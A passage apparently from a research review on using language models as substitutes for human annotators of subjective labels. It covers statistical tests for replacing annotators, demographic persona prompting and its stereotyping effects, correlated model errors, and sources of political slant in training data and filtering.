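3. Find M, the share of texts on which the model is at least as close as the annotator, and H, the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
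4. Test whether M is significantly greater than H minus an allowance for the model's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

On the football post, which the model rated 2, the second step gives these distances:

| Annotator left out | Rating | Annotator's distance from the rest | Model's distance from the rest |
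|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| B | 2 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| C | 2 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| D | 4 | 2.12 | 1.58 |
| E | 5 | 2.96 | 1.12 |

The model is closer than A, D and E, and it ties with B and C.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. The choice of allowance can decide the result. Suppose that M is 0.70 and H is 0.75 over 100 texts. With an allowance of 0.1, M has to exceed 0.65, and its margin of 0.05 is less than one standard error, which is too small to pass. With an allowance of 0.2, M has to exceed 0.55, and its margin of 0.15 is about two standard errors, which is enough to pass. The model could therefore fail as a substitute for crowd workers but pass as a substitute for experts who gave exactly the same labels.

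The test also favours models whose answers are close to the majority or average. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets a perfect score if it always gives the majority label or, for ratings, the mean. If four annotators see nothing wrong with a post and one objects, a model that sides with the objector scores worse than each of the four and only ties with the objector. The researchers note that in hate speech detection the lone objector often belongs to an underrepresented group, and they propose a variant that gives more weight to minority votes.

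The standard test was run on six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets, but not always for a good reason. Annotators who rated whether summaries were consistent with the original articles gave the top score 89 per cent of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on this question because it also gave mostly top scores. Over the whole dataset, the correlation between its ratings and the annotators' was only 0.12.

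Even when a model deserves to pass, the result shows only that it compares well with individual annotators. The model that always rates posts 0.5 too high would be closer to the right rating than a single unbiased annotator on about 62 per cent of posts, so it would have a good chance of passing. Replacing a panel of five annotators with it would still make the labels worse.

### Replacing one label in three

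The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label many of the same texts, which crowd workers often don't do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by ignoring who gave each label. It draws a random sample of texts, with three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. Then it replaces one of the three labels on every text with the model's label and calculates alpha again. It does this 300 times. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than a tenth in at least about 95 per cent of the samples. If alpha is 0.9 with only human labels, it must stay above 0.89 after the replacement, and if it is 0.2, it must stay above 0.12.

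Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 with the best prompting method for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets. No model passed on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

One of the image datasets has independent correct answers, which can be used to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer. When annotators hold different views, however, a model passes mostly by agreeing with the larger group. In simulations with two groups of annotators, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while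 one that followed the smaller group rarely did if the larger group dominated the pool.

Omar and colleagues also used the 350 chatbot conversations from the 2024 study in which Movva and colleagues could not establish whether GPT-4 matched some demographic groups better than others. Four of the newer models passed the test with the whole pool of annotators: Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. The researchers then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma, the smallest of the four, passed in every group; the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

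Omar and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch with one group that the pooled test had averaged out. They may be right, but a model passes this test only if there is enough evidence in its favor, so it can also fail because a group's labels are too noisy to provide that evidence. Running thirteen separate tests on each model also makes at least one failure more likely. Comparing how far alpha fell in each group would help show whether the models really matched Latinx annotators less well.

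Annotators agree little about these conversations. Their alpha of about 0.20 only just meets the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend. The test becomes more lenient as human agreement falls, and in Omar and colleagues' simulations a model that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha dropped below 0.1. The test also cannot detect an error that the model shares with the annotators.

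### One model playing many annotators

Giorgi and colleagues tried to compare the direction of model and human biases in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They gave Solar 10.7B each annotator's recorded attributes and had it label the same posts that person had labelled, so that every human label had a matching model label. Solar's labels showed a significant difference in only 65 of the 1,950 pairings of annotator and target attributes, compared with 900 for the human labels.

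In 36 pairings, both people and Solar showed a significant difference. The correlation between human and model intensity, which measures how one-sided the differences are, was −0.105, so the way Solar leaned gave almost no indication of the way people leaned. With only 36 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.4 and 0.2, which still rules out a close match. Three other small models gave similar results. Solar did match people in one striking case. When playing men, it marked more hate in posts aimed at gay people, with an intensity of 0.89, compared with 0.74 for male annotators. The correlation for prevalence, which measures how common the differences are, was higher, at 0.491.

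Solar's count of 65, compared with 900 for people, mainly shows that the descriptions of annotators had little effect on Solar's labels. On posts that had divided people, its labels with and without a persona still agreed with a kappa of 0.72, and the personas had even less effect on the other three models. The low count does not establish that Solar is much less biased than people, because this method compares Solar playing one kind of person with Solar playing another. If Solar marked every post about border control as hateful under every persona, its measured bias on those posts would be zero, even if most people thought them harmless. To find a slant that is present under every persona, researchers have to compare the model's labels with people's.

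Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, interpret the effect of personas in the opposite way. They gave 5,000 Bangla social media comments to 17 models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to o1. For each comment, they changed only the identity in the prompt, for example from "Female" to "Male", and counted any change in the label as evidence of bias. One comment calls for a man to be beaten with shoes and thrown out of an organisation. A model might label it "harassment" when told that the model is a man and "not hateful" when told that the model is a woman.

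Such a change is a fault in a tool meant to apply one definition of hate speech to everybody. But human groups label comments differently, so a model meant to represent a particular group should sometimes change its answer. A model could also pass this check by labelling every comment "not hateful" under every identity. Hasan and colleagues therefore also compared the models' labels with human ones, and the results were poor. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 42 per cent when playing a politician, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Larger models weren't consistently better than smaller ones, though all 17 models tested are now old.

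### News posts and TikTok comments

Comparisons of overall agreement can be misleading if the people and the model worked under different conditions. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examines political bias in news, using headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict. Three researchers put each text into one of seven categories, such as "unbiased" or "biased against Palestine". Their kappa with one another was between 0.65 and 0.68, while GPT-5's kappa with the final human labels was 0.338 when its prompt contained no guidelines.

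The three researchers, however, had a written guide and met every week to settle unclear cases. GPT-5's agreement improved substantially when the prompt defined the categories, so part of the gap came from missing instructions. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the remaining disagreements slant one way. GPT-5 would have a slant relative to the researchers if it mostly chose "unbiased" where they chose "biased against Palestine", while disagreements spread evenly over the categories would look more like noise. Because only three people set the standard, a slant in the results could also come from them.

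Hakimi and colleagues examined the direction of errors in more detail. They trained classifiers to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy in comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. They trained some on 3,800 human labels and others on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. They tested all of them on comments that three or six people had labelled, and took the majority label as correct. Classifiers trained on human labels wrongly flagged an average of 2.13 comments for every hostile one they missed. The figure was 2.15 with GPT-5.2's labels and 3.23 with Qwen's. By this measure, training on GPT-5.2's labels biased classifiers no further towards flagging comments than training on human labels did.

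Hakimi and colleagues sorted the comments by topic and found that GPT-5.2 called comments on border control hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen 55 points more often. Too few comments were about border control to noticeably affect the overall results. But either model would flag someone who wrote only about border control far more often than these annotators would.

Some of the models' apparent slant came from how the question was asked. When GPT-5.2 judged hostility in a single step, it flagged comments about welfare and economic competition 29 points more often than people did. The gap fell to less than one point when the prompt first asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. The human annotators had answered the same two questions, because people in a pilot study agreed poorly (kappa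 = 0.175) when they judged everything at once. Splitting the question didn't narrow GPT-5.2's gap on comments about border control.

Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels had more than 90 per cent confidence in 11 to 30 per cent of their errors, compared with 21 to 39 per cent for Qwen's labels and 2 to 14 per cent for human labels. One possible reason is that labels from several people sometimes contradict each other, which makes a classifier less confident, while a single model's labels are more uniform. But the classifiers trained on model labels also had more than six times as many examples, which could have raised their confidence too. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators would catch fewer of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels.

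### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several models instead of one might seem a cheap way to get the benefits of a panel. How much it helps depends on whether the models' errors are independent. Suppose each labeller has errors with a standard deviation of 1, and r is the correlation between any two labellers' errors. For a panel of n labellers,

average squared error = r + (1 − r) / n

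If r is 0.1 for five people, their error is 0.28, about the same as for three or four independent people. If r is 0.6 for five models, their error is 0.68, which is worse than for two independent labellers. Adding more models would never bring it below 0.6.

These values of r are invented, but there is evidence that models share errors on questions with right answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, about 23 per cent of them would have picked the most popular one on a typical question. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more errors. Two models from different companies,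 with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. Where the key is wrong, good models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong, which would make accurate models seem to share more errors. Offensiveness labels have a similar problem because the "key" is usually a majority vote. Several models that disagree with it in the same way might share a slant, or their labels might reflect something that most of the annotators missed.

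On subjective tasks the evidence is less direct. Combining models or prompts has brought only small gains. Omar and colleagues found that a majority vote over three prompts to the same model raised the number of passes from 75 to 83 out of 201. Calderon and colleagues found that combining several GPT and Gemini models did no better than giving a single model a few worked examples. These results fit the idea that voting mostly removes noise and leaves shared biases in place, but they don't establish it, because neither study measured how closely the models' errors were correlated.

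A panel of people can share biases too. The six people who labelled the TikTok comments were mostly white and all lived in Germany. A fair comparison would calculate r for people and for models on the same posts, separately for each topic, because models may share errors on some topics but not others. GPT-5.2 and Qwen both flagged far more comments about border control than people did. GPT-5.2 flagged the same share of comments expressing rejection of immigrants as people did, while Qwen flagged 36 percentage points more, though the sample contained only 22 such comments. Averaging the two models would halve Qwen's excess on rejection of immigrants but would still leave an excess of about 52 points on border control.

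## Asking a model to judge as a member of a group

Combining models doesn't remove a slant that they share. Another approach is demographic prompting, in which the user tells a model to judge as a person with a stated gender, race, age or other attribute would. A model might rate the football post once with no profile, and again after the line "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are Black." If the second rating is closer than the first to those of Black annotators, the model can apparently adopt some of their perspective when asked. If the first rating was already close to those of white annotators, the model may have had their perspective by default.

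### Comparing whole sets of ratings

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested both ideas on 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. Eleven were base models and twelve were instruction-tuned, including a tuned version of each base model. The texts were tweets rated for intimacy, Reddit comments rated for offensiveness and work emails rated for politeness, all from the collection that Orlikowski and colleagues had assembled. Dropping groups with too few annotators, including non-binary and Hispanic people, left 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts, or about six per text.

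They compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the spread of one group's ratings of the same text. Their measure was earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance that Santurkar and colleagues used on opinion polls. On a five-point scale,

distance = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

Here P₁ is the share the model gives to a rating of 1, P₂ is the share it gives to 1 or 2, and so on. The Qs are the same running totals for the group. The largest possible distance is 4, so the alignment score is 1 − distance/4.

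One Reddit comment in the data attacks male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and Llama 3.1 70B rated it with and without a profile:

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Llama as a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
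| Llama as a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

The men and the women both average 2.5, so comparing their averages would show no difference, although the women were far more divided. When Llama is asked to judge as a man, its running totals are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99, against 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men. The distance is 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.35, which gives a score of 0.91. When asked to judge as a woman, Llama scores 0.67.

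Without a profile, Llama would have scored 0.76 with the men and 0.64 with the women, so both profiles raised its score. But the female profile lowered its average rating from about 3.5 to 1.2, well below the women's average of 2.5. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the model has captured how a group judges.

### The default match

When given no profile, the models matched white annotators better than Black annotators, by an average of 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in tuned ones. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving about 36 per cent of the probability by one point on the scale. Averaged over the three tasks, every model was closest to college-educated annotators. The models' match to men and women differed by less than 0.01. Base models generally matched the oldest annotators best, while most tuned models best matched the youngest.

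These gaps partly reflect how many people from each group rated each text, as in the studies of group alignment that used correlations. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all five ratings scores a perfect 1 against a group whose five members each chose a different rating, but only 0.5 to 0.7 against a group with one member, whatever that person chose. Base models tend to make such flat predictions, and many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator.

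Occhipinti and colleagues checked this by keeping one random rating per group for each text. In the base models, the gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed. In the tuned models, the racial gap also shrank but kept its direction in every model. Most of the 0.089 figure came from the number of annotators, so the drop to 0.047 is poor evidence that tuning makes models fairer.

Which group a model matches by default also depends on the task. On offensiveness, tuned models matched white and Black annotators about equally well, with an average gap of only 0.023. Nine of the twelve tuned models matched people with a high-school education or less better than they matched graduates of any kind.

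### What a profile changes

Occhipinti and colleagues then gave the models profiles with one or two attributes and measured how much each profile changed the score with the group it named. Profiles improved the average score of 10 of the 11 base models, and pooled together, the base models improved with every group. Among the tuned models, five improved, five got worse and two didn't change.

The near-zero average for tuned models averages out opposite effects. Profiles moved the models' judgments closer to those of white people, men and people with college degrees, and further from those of women, Asian people and Black people. The drops were largest on offensiveness, where telling a tuned model that it was Black lowered its score with Black annotators by 0.074. For a profile of a Black woman, the drop was 0.087. On politeness, scores did not fall for any minority group.

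Larger models matched annotators better overall, but they didn't make better use of profiles. Changing the prompt's wording didn't help either. When the prompt was written as an interview in which the model introduced itself as a member of the group, the profile's effect became negative for all 16 groups in tuned models but stayed positive for all 16 in base models.

### Exaggerated differences

To find out why profiles could do harm, Occhipinti and colleagues compared the shift each profile caused with the group's actual difference from the average annotator. A faithful profile would move the model by just that difference. These are the results for offensiveness, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

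| | White | Black | Asian | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual difference | −0.018 | +0.052 | −0.003 | +0.006 | +0.003 |
| Shift in base models | −0.070 | +0.005 | −0.031 | −0.044 | −0.026 |
| Shift in tuned models | −0.026 | +0.080 | +0.010 | −0.004 | +0.039 |

Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the average, but the Black profile raised tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet the female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile leads a model to follow a stereotype of the group, in this case that its members take offence easily, instead of the group's actual judgements.

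The overshoot alone can't explain the loss of alignment. If annotators average 0.30 and Black annotators average 0.352, a model that starts at 0.30 and rises by 0.080 ends at 0.38, closer to Black annotators than before. It ends up further away only if it starts too high. A model that starts at 0.40 would rise to 0.48, and its error would grow from 0.048 to 0.128. Even a rise of 0.052, the actual difference between the two averages, would increase that model's error. The tuned models do seem to have started too high, because Occhipinti and colleagues report that upward shifts moved them away from the human ratings. The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the more alignment the model lost, with a correlation of −0.93.

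The gains need the same caution. Base models also rated comments as too offensive, and most profiles happened to lower their ratings. On politeness, models averaged 0.38 and people averaged 0.58, so almost any increase brought the models' ratings closer to people's. But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. Occhipinti and colleagues compared profiles only with a prompt that had no profile. Placebo profiles like those of Schäfer and colleagues, which gave a zodiac sign or a house number, would show how much of the gain any added sentence could produce.

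The size of the exaggeration is also uncertain. The offensiveness ratings come from POPQUORN, where Maurer and colleagues' estimate for Black annotators had a standard error of 0.16 points on the five-point scale. The gap between 0.052 and 0.080 is 0.11 points on that scale, which is smaller than the standard error.

Comparing profiles with each other removes the shift common to all of them and gives more favourable results. Black annotators' ratings were 0.070 higher than white annotators'. Ratings under the Black profile were also higher than under the white profile, by 0.075 in base models and 0.106 in tuned ones, so both kinds of model got the direction right and base models nearly matched the size. For gender, tuned models produced a difference of 0.043, while people showed almost none.

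In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in opinion polling. They had three base models and their tuned versions answer 59 questions about economics as members of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 per cent of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. The researchers suggest that a tuned model may be an assistant character playing a second character, though they add that training might instead have made its answers less varied.

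A model that exaggerates a difference between groups can also get its direction wrong. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated Koreans' answers differed from the survey results for their demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. On the one question that divided the simulated Koreans, their answers put pairs of groups in the right order in only 10 of 22 comparisons, no better than guessing.

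### Predicting a group's average

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that models can judge what a group thinks better than the group's own members can. They asked a model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than telling it to be a woman.

A woman also has to estimate what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, since she can't tell from her own reaction. For each of 120 online comments, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people said whether they found it toxic, and the percentage of each group who said yes was treated as the right answer. Other participants and the models then estimated these percentages. A single estimate from any of three GPT models had a smaller error on average than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate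 how many would find a comment toxic.

More surprisingly, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's reactions. This follows from the same split between bias and variance that allows a biased model to be more accurate than a single unbiased annotator. Suppose 60 per cent of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer is yes or no, so as an estimate of the share it is either 40 points too high or 60 points too low, and its average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If a model's estimate is off by 25 points, its squared error is 0.0625, about the same as for the average of four women's answers (0.24/4 = 0.06). The average of 50 women's answers would have a squared error of about 0.005.

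Beating one member of a group is therefore a weak test of a model. The woman who answers "no" is not mistaken, because she was asked for her own view. The result does support using a model when the aim is to estimate the group's average and the budget covers only a few people.

Amin and colleagues expect models to do best when the group is large and varied, when annotators are few, or when the only people available are outsiders. They expect people to do better when a group is small and close-knit, or when little has been written about it. People may also have a right to be asked, no matter how accurate the model is.

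Some of their evidence for these limits comes from the 350 chatbot conversations that Movva and colleagues had used. All 16 models they tested became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Part of that decline would appear with any model, because averaging fewer raters gives a noisier target. But having fewer raters can't be the whole explanation, because many models became more accurate as the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men and then to Generation Z men with no more than a high-school education.

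A model could also predict every group's answers fairly well by knowing which comments most people dislike. To test for knowledge of the groups, Amin and colleagues took the difference between two groups' answers to each comment and correlated it with the difference a model predicted. For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 for people estimating their own group's view and 0.34 for the best model, GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. For men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for the human estimators but between 0.05 and 0.08 for three strong reasoning models. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in how the groups differ, so much of the models' accuracy comes from what the groups have in common.

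### Whether the two results conflict

The studies' findings mostly don't conflict, because they made different comparisons. Occhipinti and colleagues compared a model that had a profile with the same model without one, while Amin and colleagues compared a model with people. Suppose a profile lowers a model's score with a group from 0.80 to 0.75, and one person's label would score 0.65. The profile has made the model worse, but the model still scores higher than the person.

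The studies also overlap little in the groups they cover. Amin and colleagues compared models with people only on gender, where Occhipinti and colleagues found almost no default gap. On race, Amin and colleagues had results only for models, which were generally less accurate about Black raters than about white ones, in agreement with Occhipinti and colleagues.

Answering as a member of a group differs from predicting how the group will answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three pairs of base and tuned models on both tasks. The tuned models were much worse than the base models at answering as members, but in two of the three pairs the tuned model was better at directly stating what percentage of the group would give each answer. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on predicting percentages, had the lowest error on that task.

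*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) found a larger contrast on three big surveys. The paper averaged results from five models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2 90B, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. When the prompt named the group, answers sampled one at a time scored 64, and percentages that the models output directly scored 81. Some of the difference is probably due to using only five samples, which give a rough distribution.

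Models can still predict poorly when asked how a member of a group would rate a text. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, asking how a person with certain attributes would rate a text and trying every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets. It measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. On toxicity, four of the five models did better with at least one combination of attributes than with none. Mistral 7B's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when it was told the person's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ. On politeness, four of the five did best with no attributes, and adding race cut DeepSeek-R1 7B's kappa from 0.244 to 0.101.

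Giving the model all eight attributes was never the best choice. The best results usually came from giving it one to three, but the comparison favours partial descriptions. Eight attributes form 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full set, so there are many more chances for a pair or triple to score well by luck. Picking the best-scoring set also exaggerates the gains over a prompt with no attributes. This selection can't explain why sets of four did no better than smaller ones, since there are 70 sets of four.

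Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found that the attributes that most influenced people's labels weren't reliably the ones that helped models, which makes it hard to choose attributes in advance. For example, a person's politics may strongly affect their ratings, but a model may predict the effect incorrectly.

To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could ask current models both kinds of question about the same texts and include a prompt that names no group. Until that test is done, Amin and colleagues' recommendation is safest for estimating the average view of a broad group such as women, and Occhipinti and colleagues' warning applies to anyone who wants to replace real Black annotators with simulated ones.

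### Correcting predictions with real answers

If models exaggerate in a regular way, researchers can measure the exaggeration and undo it. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the survey percentages from those that models gave. If the survey figure is usually nearer 60 per cent when a model gives an option 90, for example, the regression lowers the model's figure accordingly. They then applied it to questions that they had not used to fit it. It improved the match with the surveys in 95 per cent of the combinations of survey, model and prompt, by an average of 16.3 points out of 100. Between one and ten examples were often enough.

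The regression receives only the model's number, not the name of the group or the option, so it can't add knowledge about a group. It mainly corrects overconfidence, but it also lowers accuracy for some groups. On a survey about science and health, the average match rose from 81 to 89 for western Africa but fell from 86 to 83 for Australia and New Zealand.

Fine-tuning, which trains the model itself on survey results, can teach it how different groups answer. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), a fine-tuned model reproduced the human pattern of which groups disagree with which, including groups absent from its training. The base model's pattern was completely different. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports slightly worse results for fine-tuned models on unseen questions than on unseen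 countries.

It is less clear how much a model can learn about labels from demographics. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* disputes the negative result of *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using the same toxicity data.

The newest general models may need less help. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how a group within the country had answered. In 382 cases, the group's answer differed from the national result by too much to be sampling noise. The models got the direction of these differences right 79 to 83 per cent of the time, counting an unchanged national figure as half right. A simple statistical method based on each group's past answers scored 77 per cent, and a smaller model that Imam had fine-tuned on published statistics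 scored 84. Imam's company sells a product based on the smaller model, but the paper reports that the Claude models were more accurate than it on new questions.

Giving the model the national result removes the main source of error in Occhipinti and colleagues' study, because the model starts from the right average and only has to predict how the group differs from it. An annotation project could do the same by collecting a few ratings of each text from a general pool of annotators and asking the model only how a particular group's ratings would differ.

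### Predicting a view and holding it

A pollster can correctly predict that 89 per cent of non-binary people will find a comment toxic without finding it toxic themselves. They can also predict that most men won't find it toxic, and the two predictions are consistent, although nobody can consistently believe that the comment is both toxic and not toxic. Amin and colleagues make this distinction too, attributing the models' advantage to their statistical properties and not to lived experience. A model's skill at predicting a group's judgments therefore doesn't show whether it has a view of its own.

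Under demographic prompting, a model is closer to performing a view than holding one, and sometimes it produces a caricature. Its answer looks more like a view because it is a rating instead of a percentage. But the rating will change when the profile changes, and the size of the change may not match how any actual group differs in its ratings.

The profiles also test whether a model judges as a white person by default. If it did, telling it that it was white should change its ratings very little. Without a profile, all 12 tuned models matched white annotators better than Black ones on politeness. Yet of the five race and gender profiles, "white" changed their average rating most, by 0.051, and "Black" changed it least, by 0.003. Opposite shifts in different models may cancel out in a small average, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models' ratings resembled those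 of white annotators because the models took on a white identity by default.

A model's failure to set aside a default standard is better evidence that it has one. Amin and colleagues read the written reasoning of Qwen3 and GPT-5.4 models that were estimating what share of non-binary people would find a comment toxic. One comment included the words "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people aren't men and so weren't the target, and estimated 42 per cent. The actual figure was 89 per cent. In the reasoning the researchers read, the models tended to drift from estimating how people would react to deciding whether the comment met their own definition of toxicity.

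## Where a model's slant comes from

The standard of toxicity that Qwen3 drifted back to could have come from several sources. Annotators are an obvious possibility, because developers train models on their labels and comparisons. But models first learn from an enormous amount of other people's writing, and both the company and the user add instructions after training.

Murray-Rust and colleagues treat these stages as layers, each of which inherits material from the one below. For every layer they separate the people who shape it, the behaviour they intend, and the behaviour that results. These are some of their examples:

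| Layer | Who shapes it | What they intend | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | People who design crawlers and filters | A web corpus without harmful content | The filter also removes harmless text in some dialects |
| Later training | Raters, safety teams | Conduct set out in a written specification | Models don't always follow the specification |
| System prompt | Product teams, business clients | An identity, values and a style, usually kept secret | Political answers follow the role described |
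| Conversation | The user | A requested stance or character | The model's usual position may persist under the character |

A layer can also fail to contain what lies beneath it, which Murray-Rust and colleagues call a rupture. For example, a chatbot may reproduce a passage of its training text even though it was later trained not to.

The table shows where a slant might arise, but not how much each layer contributes. To measure that, researchers have to change one layer and hold the others fixed. Comparing finished models from different companies doesn't do this, because the models differ in every layer. Comparing one model before and after a training stage comes closer, but it measures the effect of the whole stage rather than any one part of it.

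### The training text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled English documents from six datasets used to train the open models Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to one in the four pretraining datasets, 6.28 to one in Olmo's instruction-tuning examples and 4.46 to one in its preference data, although the last two contained less political material overall.

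Over nine-tenths of the documents were neutral, so even rare sorting mistakes could distort these ratios. If the sorting mislabelled 2 per cent of neutral documents as left-leaning, those mistakes would make up about half of the documents labelled left-leaning in Olmo's main pretraining dataset. But Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets, a method that doesn't depend on the sorting, and found the same imbalance in the three pretraining datasets they could check.

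They then compared the datasets' stances with the models' on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. A dataset's stance on an issue is the number of documents in favour minus the number against, divided by their sum, so 80 for and 20 against gives 0.6. The models' stances came from their answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice quizzes. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the average correlation between the two was 0.88.

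Each of those correlations is calculated from only eight points, one per issue. The pretraining datasets also take similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, so Falcon's answers would probably match Olmo's training text about as well as Falcon's own. The correlations between models and their training data therefore can't establish that a model's own data produced its answers, and Ceron and colleagues describe the relationship as an association.

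Olmo's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions, though less strongly. No preference rater had yet influenced it directly, so the raters can't be the only source of the slant. Raters may still have influenced some base models indirectly, because pretraining data now includes synthetic text, and the models that write it may have learned from earlier raters.

Governments can shape training text too. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is a correlation, and such countries differ in many other ways. But state media can make up a large part of a model's training text in a language with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media's share of Uyghur web data at 17.8 per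 cent.

### What filters remove

Developers filter web text before training on it, and a filter can create an unintended slant. Suppose a filter deletes every page containing a listed obscenity, and speakers of one dialect, who write 10 per cent of the pages, use some of those words in friendly conversation. If the filter deletes 40 per cent of their pages and 5 per cent of everyone else's, their share of the corpus falls to 6.6 per cent. The filter for the web corpus C4 had a similar effect, disproportionately removing text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

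Researchers can see what a filter removed by comparing the corpus before and after filtering, but to learn how the removal changed a model's answers, they would have to train two models that differ only in whether the corpus was filtered.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports extra filtering of Russian-language text to remove state propaganda, partly by topic. The paper argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so web text on these subjects disproportionately repeats the state's position. If this is right, leaving the text unfiltered would also have produced a slant. Filtering still favors one side, but the paper discloses which side and why, so critics can dispute the reasons.

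### The company and the country

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from several parts of the world, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and YandexGPT. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as it supported. In a fresh conversation, the same model then rated how favourable its description was, from "very negative" to "very positive". This method resembles ordinary use more closely than a political quiz does, because the first prompt is only a request for information.

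Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. Models from different companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures with progressive values, while xAI's Grok gave higher ratings to those who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

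The title of *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* claims more than the study's design can establish. Buyl and colleagues used a company's location as a stand-in for its ideology and didn't measure what any creator believed. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the differences could come from the grading. The journal version says location could matter through the choice of training data, the languages a model supports, and moderation policies that follow local norms or laws. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* adds that training data and regulation are hard to separate, because decades of censorship have shaped the Chinese text available for training.

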